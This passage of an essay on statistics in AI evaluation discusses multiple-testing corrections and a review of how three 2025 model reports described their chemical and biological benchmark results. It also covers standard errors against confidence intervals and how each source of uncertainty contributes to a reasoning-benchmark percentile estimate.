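*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses Holm's method for several candidate models as well as several tests. If researchers expect to fall back on another model when the first one fails, the paper advises them to include that model in the count from the start. Developers with a more cautious version in reserve could do the same.

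### What published reports contain

Published reports usually omit several of the entries in version A's table. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reviewed three reports from spring 2025 on tests of chemical and biological knowledge in OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared the reports with STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to judge such tests.

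Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were met only in part, and 7 were not met by any report. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete description of what results would have changed its conclusion. The last omission matters most for threshold decisions, because readers can't tell whether the developer chose the standard before or after seeing the scores.

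All three companies used some form of the same virology test. Only Google's report gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but Google left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included. STREAM's summary checklist includes a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, but not the number of sessions the runs came from. A report could therefore meet that criterion by giving version A's 20 runs and a standard error half the correct size.

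The virology test also shows an error that repetition can't remove. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's makers required all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. More runs of the easier version would have measured the apparent tie more precisely without revealing this difference.

The review covers only three reports, all more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Error bars have become more common since, but their meaning is often unclear. Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that developers often report averages without error bars. When their charts do include them, the bars almost always show standard errors, often without a clear label. Readers tend to assume that a bar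 of one standard error on either side of the mean is nearly certain to contain the true value, but it does so only about 68% of the time, or about 63% with five batches. For version A, the bar would run from 94.3 to 95.7, whereas a two-sided 95% interval runs from 93.0 to 97.0.

*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) reports both a best estimate and a cautious one. The study adapted a detective board game into a reasoning test with 37 questions and compared AI models with five computer science students. The best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, and the cautious estimate put the model at the 86th percentile or higher, with 95% confidence.

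The researchers also calculated how much each source of uncertainty contributed.

| Source of uncertainty | 95% interval for GPT-5's percentile |
|---|---|
| Five repeat runs | 96–98 |
| 37 questions | 90–100 |
| Five people | 93–100 |
| All three | 86–100 |

Repeating the runs would therefore have narrowed the interval very little, but adding questions and people would have helped. The 86 is the lower end of a two-sided interval, so its nominal confidence as a one-sided bound is 97.5%.

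Even the cautious figure may be too high, because resampling five people has the same weakness as resampling five batches. If human scores follow a bell curve, applying the prediction formula for a future batch to a sixth student gives about a 92% chance that the student would score below GPT-5. The best estimate implies 98%. The interval also leaves out error from the grader, GPT-4.1, whose grades exactly matched people's 87.4% of the time. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the cautious end of the interval would be the upper end, the 100th percentile.
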